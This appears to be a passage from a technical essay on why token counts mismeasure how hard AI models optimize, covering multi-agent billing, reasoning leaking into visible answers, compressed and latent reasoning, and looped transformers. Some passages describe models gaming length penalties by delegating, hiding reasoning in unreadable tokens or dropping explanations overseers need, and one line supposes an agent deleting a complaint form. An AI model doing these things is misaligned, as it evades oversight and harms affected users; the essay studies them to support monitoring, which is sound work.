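OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a beta feature that lets a single request start multiple agents, so users no longer have to organize parallel work themselves. A root agent creates subagents, which can work at the same time, exchange messages and create further subagents. The root agent then combines their results into one answer. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the depth of this tree or the total number of subagents. Developers can tell the root agent when to delegate, for example only when the user asks.

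xAI, the developer of Grok, lets users choose between 4 and 16 agents for a request. According to xAI's *Model Capabilities*, the user normally receives only the tool calls and final response of the leading agent. The other agents' reasoning and outputs are encrypted, and the response includes them only on request. But xAI charges for all the input, output and reasoning tokens of every agent, so the bill covers work that the user can't read.

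These teams do more than best-of-n sampling. The agents may divide up a task and read each other's work, and the leader can write an answer that none of the others proposed. The KL bound doesn't apply here, because it holds only when the final answer is one of n independent samples. A token total measures how much text the agents generated, but no simple formula converts it into selection pressure.

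Agents also have to read one another's messages, which count as input. APIYI, which resells access to AI models, reports sending an ordinary prompt of about 40 tokens to a multi-agent version of Grok 4.20. The bill listed 39,263 input tokens and 9,997 completion tokens, so counting only completion tokens would have left out about four-fifths of the total. This was a single test and may not be typical.

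The same work by several agents can also appear as one request or as many. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (2026), a post on an independent developer's blog, explains that OpenAI's Codex tool can start subagents from the user's computer, where each makes separate requests, while the newer feature runs them on OpenAI's servers within a single request. A developer who counts tokens per request could therefore get a very different figure after switching to the newer feature, even if the agents do the same work.

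OpenAI advises developers to estimate costs across all the calls a task needs, including retries and the work of subagents. Its service for running agents records usage for the turns of root agents and subagents, which developers can use to calculate a total for the task. For a team of agents run from the user's computer, the developer has to add up the separate requests.

### Counting per call, per branch and per task

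A developer can count the tokens in the largest single call, along the longest branch, or over the whole task. A branch is a sequence of calls in which each call needs the result of the previous one. The table applies the three counts to example systems and leaves out tokens used for selection.

| System | Largest call | Longest branch | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call of 8,000 tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
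| 16 parallel calls of 8,000 tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 | 128,000 |
| 16 successive calls of 8,000 tokens | 8,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| A lead agent that writes 4,000 tokens, waits for three subagents to write 20,000 each, then writes 4,000 more | 20,000 | 28,000 | 68,000 |

Counting per call is the easiest option, because providers already let users cap each request. But it gives the first three systems the same count, although two of them generate sixteen times as many tokens as the other. A cap per call also gives developers a reason to split work into more calls. Training could have the same effect on an agent that can create subagents. If a length penalty covers only the lead agent's own tokens, the agent can earn a higher reward by delegating, even if the total amount of work stays the same.

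The length of the longest branch is a better guide to waiting time and to how long a chain of dependent steps the system can write out. Capping it restricts plans in which each step builds on the previous one, but leaves the number of parallel attempts unlimited. This is a serious gap for mild optimization, because an agent can think of deleting the complaint form in a short trace, and sampling 256 short traces is a good way to find that idea.

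The total for the task comes closest of the three to measuring the amount of computation, if it includes every subagent, retry and abandoned draft. Some methods discard many drafts early, as Think@n does with half of its responses after 50 tokens. The developer also has to include the selector's tokens and decide where one task ends and the next begins. Totals from different tools may not be comparable, as Ou and colleagues warn about their own results, where each tool supplied its own token counts.

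A developer who wants to limit optimization in best-of-n should directly cap the number of candidates and the number of times the system selects among them. Sixteen samples of 500 tokens allow as much selection as sixteen samples of 8,000, although the longer samples use 16 times as many tokens in total. The log should also record which selector made the choice and what it scored. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether 128,000 tokens came from a vote that almost never returns a rare plan or from a search that returns it whenever it appears.

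## Reasoning moved into the visible answer or packed into fewer tokens

The thinking-token count for a single answer can fall even when the model and prompt stay the same. The model can reason in the visible answer, which the count leaves out, or reach the same answer with a shorter trace. A developer who looks only at the count can't tell whether one of these happened or the model optimized less.

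### Reasoning with thinking switched off

Many open-weight models are hybrids, meaning the same weights can answer with or without a thinking trace. To switch thinking off in Qwen3, the software adds an empty thinking block to the prompt, and the model starts writing right after it. The model can still reason in its answer, which researchers call thinking leakage.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B, with thinking on and off, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size that has no thinking mode. The table gives the average length of the whole output in tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

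| Questions | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 11,395 (63%) | 4,062 (24%) | 1,729 (7%) |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 4,384 (93%) | 958 (83%) | 703 (60%) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 7,451 (59%) | 1,365 (48%) | 775 (30%) |

On AIME24, switching thinking off lowers the thinking-token count to zero but shortens the output by only 64 percent. The remaining text contains some signs of a thinking trace, such as the reflection words "wait" and "hmm". Across all its AIME24 answers, Qwen3-8B wrote 184 reflection words with thinking off and 12,184 with thinking on. The older model wrote none.

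Wang, Yang and colleagues also used another language model to judge the answers, and it classified 92 to 100 percent of the answers Qwen3 models wrote with thinking off as containing reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge's category covers any chain of thought in the visible answer, and in the example they print, the user asks the model to reason step by step.

A controlled comparison gives better evidence. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained one copy of a base model only on direct answers and another, the hybrid, on a mixture of direct answers and thinking traces. On MATH-500, the direct-only model averaged 430 tokens and got 53 percent right. The hybrid with thinking off averaged 2,971 tokens and got 77 percent right, so the thinking examples changed how it wrote direct answers. The effect was much smaller on AIME24, where the hybrid averaged 854 tokens with thinking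 off.

Leakage also depends on how the developer trains the hybrid. A revised recipe used more data, trained the thinking mode before the off mode, and used different questions for the two modes. It cut the average direct answer on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 without reducing accuracy in either mode.

A developer can also make a model skip its reasoning when it has no setting to turn reasoning off. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled the thinking block of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model wrote its solution straight away. On two sets of theorem-proving problems, it succeeded about as often as with a full trace and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On most other tasks, it was less accurate with a single attempt, but the gap closed when it could make several.

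LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was an exception, because emptying the thinking block barely reduced the total number of tokens. The model probably wrote in its answer much of what it would otherwise have written in the trace. Counting only thinking tokens would make it look as if almost all of the reasoning had disappeared.

The empty block also works well with parallel sampling. For theorem proving, Ma and colleagues sampled many short answers and used a proof checker to pick a valid one. This matched the accuracy of a single answer with full thinking, while the longest sample was a seventh as long and all the samples together used a quarter of the tokens. On olympiad mathematics, where no checker was available, they selected answers by combining a vote with the model's confidence. They got 55.8 percent right, compared with 54.1 percent for full thinking, and the longest sample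 was a ninth as long. In both cases, a developer could limit thinking to one fixed sentence without lowering the success rate.

### Training with thinking switched off

Some developers train hybrid models with thinking off, hoping for better answers with little compute. Two studies from 2026 tested whether the improvement comes from a new skill or from the model's existing thinking mode.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with thinking off. For each problem, the model wrote five answers, and training made the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward depended only on the final answer. On 90 competition problems, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Its average answer grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and reflection words rose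 from 1.3 to 13 per answer, while the thinking-token count would have stayed at zero.

The trained model might only have appeared to think, and improved for some other reason. To test this, Zhu and colleagues edited its activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They first ran the original model over the same text with thinking on and off, and used the differences to choose the directions at each layer that separate the two modes. They chose just eight directions per layer, in a 4,096-dimensional activation space.

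The trained model then answered the problems again while the original model processed the same tokens. As the trained model wrote, the software replaced its values along those eight directions with the original model's. Everything else that training had changed stayed in place.

The original model got 18.9 percent of its 180 attempts right, the trained model got 41.1 percent, and the trained model with the edit got 24.4 percent. The edit removed 30 of the 40 additional correct answers, or 75 percent of the gain, and shortened the average answer from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. As controls, Zhu and colleagues exchanged eight random directions, which removed none of the gain, and the eight directions along which activations vary most in general, which removed 22 percent. Copying the trained model's values into the original model raised its accuracy to 30.0 percent, which reproduced half of the gain.

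Zhu and colleagues also traced how the off switch works. A transformer's layers use attention heads to draw information from earlier tokens, and a few heads attend strongly to the empty thinking block. When the researchers stopped the 5 percent of heads that attended most to the block from using it, the original model's activations moved 78 percent of the way towards thinking mode. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads moved them 3 percent. Much of the change from training passed through the same few heads, which suggests that training weakened the effect of the empty block.

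Another test exaggerated the change that training had made to the weights. Accuracy rose to 0.72 but never passed the 0.74 that the original model reached with thinking on. The altered models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, although they had never opened one. The marker appeared about 91 percent of the way through the answer, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode.

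No one had rewarded the model for avoiding the thinking block or for writing longer answers. But among answers to the same problem, the correct ones were slightly more like thinking traces than the wrong ones, so rewarding correctness also favoured leakage. Closing the thinking block and rewarding correct answers can therefore be enough to move reasoning into the visible answer, even without a penalty on thinking tokens.

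Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, used a simpler edit and covered more kinds of training. They computed a single direction by subtracting the average activation at one layer with thinking off from the average with thinking on. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the original model's activations at every token it writes. With the best multiple, the original model gained 92 to 110 percent as much accuracy as the best trained version did.

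Counter-steering tests whether a trained model depends on the shift. It measures how far training moved the model along the direction, then subtracts exactly that amount while the model writes. Liu and Honavar call the share of the gain that disappears the leakage ratio:

leakage ratio = (A_trained − A_counter-steered) / (A_trained − A_original)

where each A is an accuracy with thinking off. It ranged from 42 to 79 percent across nine trained versions that had improved and moved towards thinking mode. These came from three models and three training methods.

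General damage from the edit probably doesn't explain the accuracy loss. Subtracting a random direction barely changed accuracy. Two other trained versions had moved away from thinking mode and become less accurate, and undoing their shift made them more accurate. Counter-steering made the models repeat themselves more, but 91 percent of the accuracy loss remained when Liu and Honavar looked only at answers that ended normally.

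The percentages depend on what the researchers edit. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, exchanging one direction removed 22 percent of the gain and exchanging eight removed 75 percent. Liu and Honavar warn that the gain left after counter-steering may include leakage that their single direction misses. Both studies used small open models, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and tested them only on competition mathematics. The ratio measures the share of an accuracy gain that depends on leakage, not the share of the reasoning that moved into the answer.

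### Reasoning in code and comments

Coding agents can also reason in the comments of the programs they write. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 to solve mathematics problems while reasoning only in code, only in comments, in both, in neither, or in their usual way.

Without a token limit, reasoning in comments was at least as accurate as reasoning the usual way in most combinations of model and problem set. On the hardest problems, three of the four models got only 3 to 10 percent right when they answered without written reasoning. They needed to write the reasoning somewhere, but putting it in comments made little difference. However, the instructions came in a system prompt, which a model may not follow completely.

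Reasoning in code also moved some of the work out of the model, because Su and colleagues took the answer from the program's output. A program of a few lines can test a million candidates, and neither a count of the model's tokens nor an estimate of its FLOPs includes that search.

A developer whose model fails when a token limit shortens its trace has a reason to ask for direct answers or code instead. Su and colleagues capped each format at a percentage of its normal length, so the formats did not have equal numbers of tokens. At 50 percent, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17 percent right with a shortened trace and 53 percent with no written reasoning. At 30 percent, Gemini got nothing right when it reasoned in comments and 43 percent right when it used code.

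The amount that a thinking-only count leaves out also varies with effort. In *The Reasoning Tax*, thinking accounted for a median of 94.7 percent of the cost of runs with reasoning on. Its share was low mainly at low effort or on tasks with long final answers. GPT-5.5's thinking share rose from high to extra-high effort. If the prompt and answer cost the same at both levels, that rise implies about 1.8 times as many thinking tokens at extra-high effort.

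The count is therefore likely to be least complete at low effort, the setting someone would choose if they wanted mild optimization. In one extreme case, a Grok model without reasoning wrote 870,000 tokens on a benchmark, while the version with reasoning wrote 48,000. *The Reasoning Tax* excludes this case from its averages as a probable malfunction.

### What a length penalty rewards

A model can also shorten its whole output without becoming less accurate. Developers usually train for this with a length penalty, and the details of the reward affect which shortcuts the model learns. If short answers always earn something, the model may learn to write short wrong ones. *HMPO* (2026) prevents this by multiplying two rewards:

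R = R_acc × R_token

R_acc is the reward for a correct final answer. R_token is zero unless the answer is correct and shorter than a budget, which adapts during training. R_token shrinks along a cosine curve as the length approaches the budget.

*ExpThink* (2026) tested how harsh such a penalty can be on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When long correct answers received no reward, the model learned to write very short answers and lost accuracy. With a reward of 0.5 for long correct answers, it got 82.2 percent right on MATH-500 with an average of 1,417 tokens. Raising the reward to 0.7 increased accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on most benchmarks but made answers more than 50 percent longer.

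If a short correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a long correct answer gets 0.5, writing at length has a higher expected reward only if it more than doubles the chance of being right. If the long answer gets 0.7, it must raise that chance by a factor of more than about 1.4. After training with such a reward, the token count reflects the developer's chosen length penalty as well as the difficulty of the problem.

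A length penalty can also apply only above a threshold, so that the model gains nothing by shortening traces already below it. In *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, the model earns the full length reward up to 1,596 tokens, and the reward then falls linearly up to a limit of 4,096.

Even at equal accuracy, the length of a trace depends on how the developer applies the length penalty. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares two penalties on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 4,676 tokens when the penalty was spread evenly over the steps of a trace and 3,486 when it varied from step to step, with 53.4 percent accuracy both times. About a quarter of the first model's tokens were therefore unnecessary for that accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show whether they were padding or whether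 the second model had learned to do the same reasoning in less text.

### Absorbing written steps

Multiplication is a clearer test, because a worked solution in a fixed format contains no padding. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model, to write out long multiplication before the answer. They then kept training it while deleting tokens from the start of the working in the training examples, eight more on each pass through the data, until no working remained. At every stage, the model had to get from the question to the first remaining step without writing the deleted part.

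For two nine-digit numbers, the full working takes 246 tokens and the answer 19. The table compares three ways of training the same model.

| Training | Tokens of working | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Working written out | 246 | 100% |
| Working removed gradually | 0 | 99% |
| Answers only from the start | 0 | 0% |

The last two models are the same size and use the same number of tokens and FLOPs per answer, so neither count can distinguish them, yet one is almost always right and the other never is. The difference comes entirely from training. Deng and colleagues at first trained the accurate model on worked examples, and it learned to carry out the calculation in its layers.

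The method is less successful on tasks with more varied reasoning. Deng and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got 68 percent of school mathematics problems right with written steps, 51 percent after the steps were gradually removed, and 38 percent when trained on answers alone. Phi-3, a smaller model, scored 74, 31 and 28 percent under the same conditions, so it kept almost none of the benefit of written steps. Even in multiplication, GPT-2 Small couldn't absorb all the steps for eleven-digit numbers. With part of the working removed, it still got more than 70 percent right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote everything out.

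The multiplication results also come from narrow training, with 808,000 examples for each size of number. They show that a model can do without its written steps, but not how often an ordinary length penalty has this effect.

### An invented vocabulary

Another way to shorten a trace is to replace its words with new tokens. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models 64 initially meaningless tokens and trained the models to reason in sequences of at most 128 tokens from this set, a method they call abstract chain of thought.

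Training begins with examples that contain a question, an ordinary written trace, a sequence of new tokens and an answer. The model can use the written trace when it processes the new tokens but not when it writes the answer, so anything useful in the trace has to reach the answer through the new tokens. The model then learns to produce the new tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both steps, Ramji and colleagues apply reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring the answers.

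The table compares Qwen3-8B after this training with the same model trained to reason in ordinary language. Token counts include both the trace and the visible answer, and HotpotQA scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model produces.

| Questions | Ordinary language | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1,671 tokens (92.6) | 144 tokens (90.8) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 1,382 tokens (51.5) | 174 tokens (50.5) |
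| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 735 tokens (58.1) | 171 tokens (58.8) |
| AIME 2025 | 9,343 tokens (25.6) | 3,438 tokens (24.4) |

On MATH-500, the output is 11.6 times shorter and accuracy falls by 1.8 percentage points. The extra positions alone don't explain why the drop is so small. When Ramji and colleagues inserted 128 identical pause tokens instead, the model scored 78.6 percent, below the 82.4 percent it got with ordinary prompting and no further training.

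On AIME, the model probably both packed its reasoning into fewer tokens and moved some of it into the visible answer. The abstract trace can't exceed 128 tokens, so about 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens must be in the answer if the figures include both parts, as they do for MATH-500. The thinking-token count alone would be about 70 times smaller than the full output of the model that reasons in ordinary language, but the total output is less than three times smaller. The trace seems to have been too short for these harder problems, so the model did much of its reasoning in the answer.

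An invented vocabulary also prevents developers from reading an unusually long trace to learn why it is long.

### Telling padding from packed reasoning

When training lowers a model's token count without lowering its accuracy, the model may have dropped padding or packed more reasoning into each token, and it takes another experiment to tell which. Dropping padding makes the count more useful, because the remaining tokens are closer to what the problem requires. If each token instead holds more reasoning, the count is less useful, because 1,000 tokens represent more reasoning than they did before training.

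Ramji and colleagues tested the effect of shortening the trace further by stopping it after 32 tokens and making the model answer. On MATH-500, this lowered accuracy by 6.0 percentage points with the invented vocabulary and 11.8 points with ordinary language. The cut removed at most 96 invented tokens but probably more than a thousand ordinary ones, so each invented token seems to matter much more on average. The test may understate the loss of accuracy in both cases, since the model can continue to reason in its answer after the cut.

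Ramji and colleagues also shuffled the invented tokens, which lowered accuracy from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, about what the original model scored with ordinary prompting. If the tokens only gave the model extra time to compute, their order would probably matter less.

To test whether training with a length penalty removed only padding, a developer could take the original model's traces, delete the kind of passage that the penalty removed, and ask the original model to answer from the rest. If it does as well as before, the passages were padding. If it does worse while the newly trained model succeeds with the shorter trace, the new model has probably learned to do more with each token. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites an existing training method that tries to detect which opening part of a trace the model needs.

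In practice, models probably do some of both, which may explain how Zeng and colleagues shortened a Qwen model's responses so much without lowering its accuracy.

### Counting every token

The obvious fix is to count completion tokens, which include the visible answer as well as the trace. The table applies the reasoning-token and completion-token counts to some of the changes described above.

| Change | Thinking tokens | Completion tokens | Accuracy |
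|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on AIME24, thinking switched off (Wang, Yang and colleagues) | Fall to 0 | 11,395 → 4,062 | 63% → 24% |
| Qwen3-8B trained with thinking off (Zhu and colleagues) | Stay at 0 | 2,700 → 7,200 | 17% → 43% |
| Nine-digit multiplication, steps absorbed (Deng and colleagues) | 246 → 0 | 265 → 19 | 100% → 99% |
| MATH-500, invented vocabulary (Ramji and colleagues) | Fall to 128 or fewer | 1,671 → 144 | 92.6% → 90.8% |

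Counting all completion tokens corrects for reasoning that moves into the visible answer. In the first two rows, the completion-token count falls when the model becomes less accurate and rises when it becomes more accurate, while the thinking-token count excludes all the reasoning in the answer. But counting completion tokens doesn't correct for reasoning packed into fewer tokens. In the last two rows, the count falls to less than a tenth of its earlier value, although the model solves almost as many problems and so, measured by accuracy, its optimization power has hardly changed.

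Counting all tokens, including those in the visible answer, also adds noise. A long report takes more tokens than a single number, even if the report takes little thought. A developer can reduce this noise by comparing only tasks that call for similar answers. A bigger problem is that token counts leave out the computation done by programs the model writes and runs.

If a model is trained to use fewer completion tokens instead of fewer reasoning tokens, it is no longer rewarded for moving its reasoning into the answer. But training still rewards it for packing its reasoning into fewer tokens, and also for leaving out explanations and code comments that people need to check its work.

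A developer should therefore log accuracy, thinking tokens and visible tokens separately. If thinking tokens fall while visible tokens rise on the same tasks, the model has probably moved its reasoning into the visible answer. If both fall and accuracy holds, the developer needs a test like the ones above before concluding that the model has only cut unnecessary words.

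## Reasoning in latent states

Ramji and colleagues gave their models an invented vocabulary that was unreadable, but a developer could still count its tokens. A model can also carry intermediate results in its internal vectors without turning them into tokens, which researchers call latent reasoning. Every language model does some of this within each forward pass, and several newer designs allow much more, so even an honestly reported thinking-token count misses part of the work. The newer designs still compute in discrete steps, and anyone who runs the software can count those instead.

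### Pause and filler tokens

The simplest way to add computation without adding content is to give the model extra token positions. Pause tokens are special tokens that developers add to the vocabulary for this purpose. Filler tokens are ordinary text without meaning, such as a dot repeated a hundred times. The model runs a full forward pass at each position, and later tokens can use the results through attention.

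Extra positions help less than the amount of added computation suggests. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that when an ordinary model computes something in one layer, only higher layers can use the result, even at later positions. The result has to become a written token to return to the first layer. A pause token is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back. A hundred pauses give the model a hundred more passes in parallel, but the number of layers still limits its longest chain of dependent steps.

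Pauses are easy to count, because each is one token and takes one pass. The developer only has to check which total includes them, since pauses that the software adds to the prompt count as input tokens. But the count can rise without any benefit, as it did with the pause tokens Ramji and colleagues inserted.

### Coconut

After an ordinary model writes a token, the next forward pass starts from that token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the first layer. This step discards most of the information in the last layer's output vector. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the chosen token carries at most 16 bits, while the output vector may hold thousands of numbers.

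In 2024, Hao and colleagues proposed a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In latent mode, the software feeds the model's final vector back as the next input, so the model goes through its layers again without choosing a token. After some number of these steps, the model returns to writing text, and its answer can draw on the latent steps through attention.

An ordinary model has never seen such inputs, so it needs further training. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) explains that Hao and colleagues fine-tune the model on written reasoning chains. Their training is similar to Deng and colleagues' gradual removal of the working from multiplication problems, but it replaces the deleted text with latent steps. Hao and colleagues' results come from GPT-2, a small model.

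Latent steps are as easy to count as tokens. Each takes one forward pass and about as much arithmetic as a written token. If six latent steps replace 60 thinking tokens, the thinking-token count falls by 60 and the number of passes by 54, so most of the apparent saving in arithmetic is real. The developer mainly loses the written reasoning. Each latent step can carry more information forward than a token, so six latent steps may do more reasoning than six tokens would.

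### Looped transformers

A looped transformer can do far more arithmetic without producing more tokens, because it runs some of its layers several times, with the same weights, before it emits a token. Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two layers process the input, four form a core that repeats, and two turn the result into a prediction.

The core starts with a vector of random numbers for each position and combines it with the output of the first two layers. It then runs repeatedly, each time combining its previous result with that same output. Geiping and colleagues trained the model on 800 billion tokens and picked the number of loops at random for each batch, so the model learned to work with different amounts of computation. Whoever runs the model can therefore choose the number of loops.

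The table shows the model's accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, which it answers without writing any reasoning. The number of layer passes is the number of fixed layers plus the number of loops times the number of looped layers, following the formula in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026).

| Loops | Layer passes per token | ARC-Easy (school science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
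|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 24.1% | 29.3% |
| 4 | 20 | 49.1% | 28.0% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 36 | 65.1% | 35.2% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 68 | 69.5% | 37.7% | 64.7% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 65.2% |

The thinking-token count is zero in every row, yet accuracy on ARC-Easy doubles with more loops. More loops also help when the model writes out its reasoning. On school mathematics problems, it got none right with one loop and 42 percent right with 32, under the more lenient of two scoring rules.

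With 32 loops, the model does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. An estimate of FLOPs based on the token count and the 3.5 billion stored parameters would be too low by a factor of about 14.

### Fewer tokens, more computation

Suppose an ordinary model has 24 layers and writes 10,000 thinking tokens. A looped model of the same size runs its 20 middle layers four times per token and writes 5,000 thinking tokens. The looped model writes half as many thinking tokens, but its middle layers run 20,000 times instead of 10,000, so they do twice as much computation.

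The ratio for the whole model is a little lower, because four layers still run only once per token. The ordinary model makes 24 × 10,000 = 240,000 layer passes. The looped one makes (4 + 4 × 20) × 5,000 = 420,000, or 1.75 times as many. In general,

ratio of computation = t × (1 + s × (r − 1))

where t is the ratio of token counts, s is the share of layers in the loop and r is the number of loops. With half the tokens and four loops, the two models do equal work when a third of the layers are in the loop. If more layers are in the loop, the model with the lower token count does more arithmetic. The formula leaves out attention.

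### How many loops actually ran

The number of loops can vary from token to token. Geiping and colleagues tried stopping the core once two successive loops gave nearly the same prediction for the next token. The model took 3.5 more loops on average on questions about moral scenarios than on questions about high-school mathematics. The developer of such a model has to add up the loops over all tokens.

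Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance, has a learned gate that selects which loop supplies the output. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, with eight loops at first and four later. The larger reasoning version runs 48 layers four times, or 192 layer passes per token. But Raschka notes that the published software seems to compute all four loops before it selects an output, even when that output comes from an earlier loop.

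Some loops have no effect on the result. In one failed training run by Geiping and colleagues, the core learned to ignore its previous state, and the model predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32, even though 32 loops took about 16 times as many layer passes.

Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure in *Closing the Loop*. Early in training, a gate can learn to exit after the first loop, and the later loops then stop learning. The training loss did not show this, so they recommend monitoring the exits directly.

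### How far extra loops help

For the model in the table above, going from 16 loops to 32 nearly doubles the layer passes but adds less than one percentage point of accuracy on any of the three question sets. The number of loops that helps also depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with none, about 20 with one, and about 32 with 25 to 50.

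To measure the effect of each loop, Marchenko and colleagues trained a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters and, for comparison, two ordinary models on the same 310 billion tokens. DROP scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores measure accuracy.

| Model | Layer passes per token | GSM8K (school mathematics) | DROP (reading) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
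| Ordinary, 1.4 billion | 24 | 69.1 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Looped, 1 loop | 24 | 60.7 | 22.2 | 40.8 |
| Looped, 2 loops | 48 | 76.5 | 45.0 | 52.6 |
| Looped, 3 loops | 72 | 81.6 | 57.4 | 55.9 |
| Looped, 4 loops | 96 | 83.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 |
| Ordinary, 3.9 billion | 72 | 82.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |

With a single loop, the looped model does worse than an ordinary model of the same size, so it relies on its later loops. But the fourth loop adds only 1.7 points on GSM8K, and in a separate run with eight loops, loops five to eight barely reduced the training loss. Marchenko and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between the models may be chance.

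The amount of work in a loop also varies between models. Four loops through this model's 24 layers make 96 layer passes, while 32 loops through the earlier model's four-layer core make 128. The loop counts alone would suggest a much larger difference.

### Loops compared with extra parameters

A developer could use the same computation to run a larger model without loops. In the table, the model with three loops and the 3.9-billion-parameter model do about the same arithmetic per token. The larger model scored as well or better on all 12 benchmarks that Marchenko and colleagues used, and required less computation to train. The looped model's advantage is that it stores 37 percent as many parameters.

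Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated the exchange rate from 116 small training runs with one, two, four or eight loops. They compared models that made the same number of layer passes and fitted a formula for the size of an ordinary model that would predict text equally well:

effective parameters = N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

Here N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop and N_loop the number inside it. If the formula measured arithmetic, the exponent would be 1, because four loops take four times as much computation as one. But four loops improve prediction only as much as having about 1.9 times as many looped weights would. A 410-million-parameter model with four loops did as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. The looped core in the worked example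 therefore did twice the arithmetic, but not necessarily twice the useful reasoning.

Adding loops to a model after its main training may not improve it. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added loops to Qwen3.5 models and compared each with a copy given the same extra training but no loop. On two sets of mathematics problems, the loop raised the 0.8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 44.2 to 48.3 percent. It made no significant difference to the 4-billion and 9-billion models, although every token took 25 percent more computation.

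Looping layers works better in mixture-of-experts models, because a developer can make the layers narrower to offset the added computation and then add experts to restore the number of parameters. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and unlooped models with the same arithmetic per token, total parameters and attention memory. The models that ran the middle half of their layers twice reached the same prediction quality with 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation. The largest models had 54 billion parameters, excluding embeddings.

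In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Loopie, a model in which every layer runs twice before the next one starts. Its larger version has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token. They report that this version clearly beats an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same computing budget, measured as training time. By their own rough estimate, Loopie's layers do 42 percent more arithmetic, but Loopie saves time by running the hardware more efficiently.

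Both of these designs use two loops, as does Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026. If commercial models also use two, looping would at most about double the computation per token without changing the token count. Many models differ by more than that in active parameters. News reports say that GPT-6 Astra uses loops, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### Full-bandwidth transformers

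Coconut replaces some tokens with vectors. The full-bandwidth transformer that Wang, Cai and colleagues designed keeps every token and sends a vector along with it. At each step, the next input is

u = (W₁h) × g(W₂e)

where h is the final vector from the previous step, e is the embedding of the token just written, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and g squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The multiplication pairs up the numbers in the two vectors. An intermediate result can now return to the first layer without appearing in the text, and the latent state can run along the whole output.

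The feedback adds less than 1 percent to the arithmetic per token, so the token count still measures computation about as well as it does for an ordinary model. But it doesn't measure how much reasoning passed from step to step outside the text. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, the feedback often shortened reasoning on mathematics problems. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Wang, Cai and colleagues suspect that the tuning examples, which came from models reasoning in words, taught the model to write out more of its reasoning again.

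Feedback also improved accuracy. After instruction tuning, a model trained on 200 billion tokens solved 67.9 percent of GSM8K problems with feedback and 64.5 percent with the same weights but no feedback. An ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens solved 62.9 percent. The comparison with the ordinary model is slightly biased toward feedback, because the feedback model's main training run used 1.28 times as much computation.

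The software can also run the prompt through the model several times, feeding the vectors back each time. With two feedback passes, a model trained on 100 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 400 billion on tests that didn't require long answers. These passes add no output tokens, so a developer has to log them separately.

### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model revises many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Google DeepMind built one such model, DiffusionGemma, from a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and improves it in a series of denoising steps.

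In each step, the model reads the prompt and the current canvas and predicts a token for every position. The software keeps the predictions the model is confident about and replaces the others with new random tokens. For each position, it also gives the next step a vector that blends the likely candidates. The process ends when the model is confident in its predictions and they have stopped changing. This usually takes 12 to 16 steps, and the maximum is 48.

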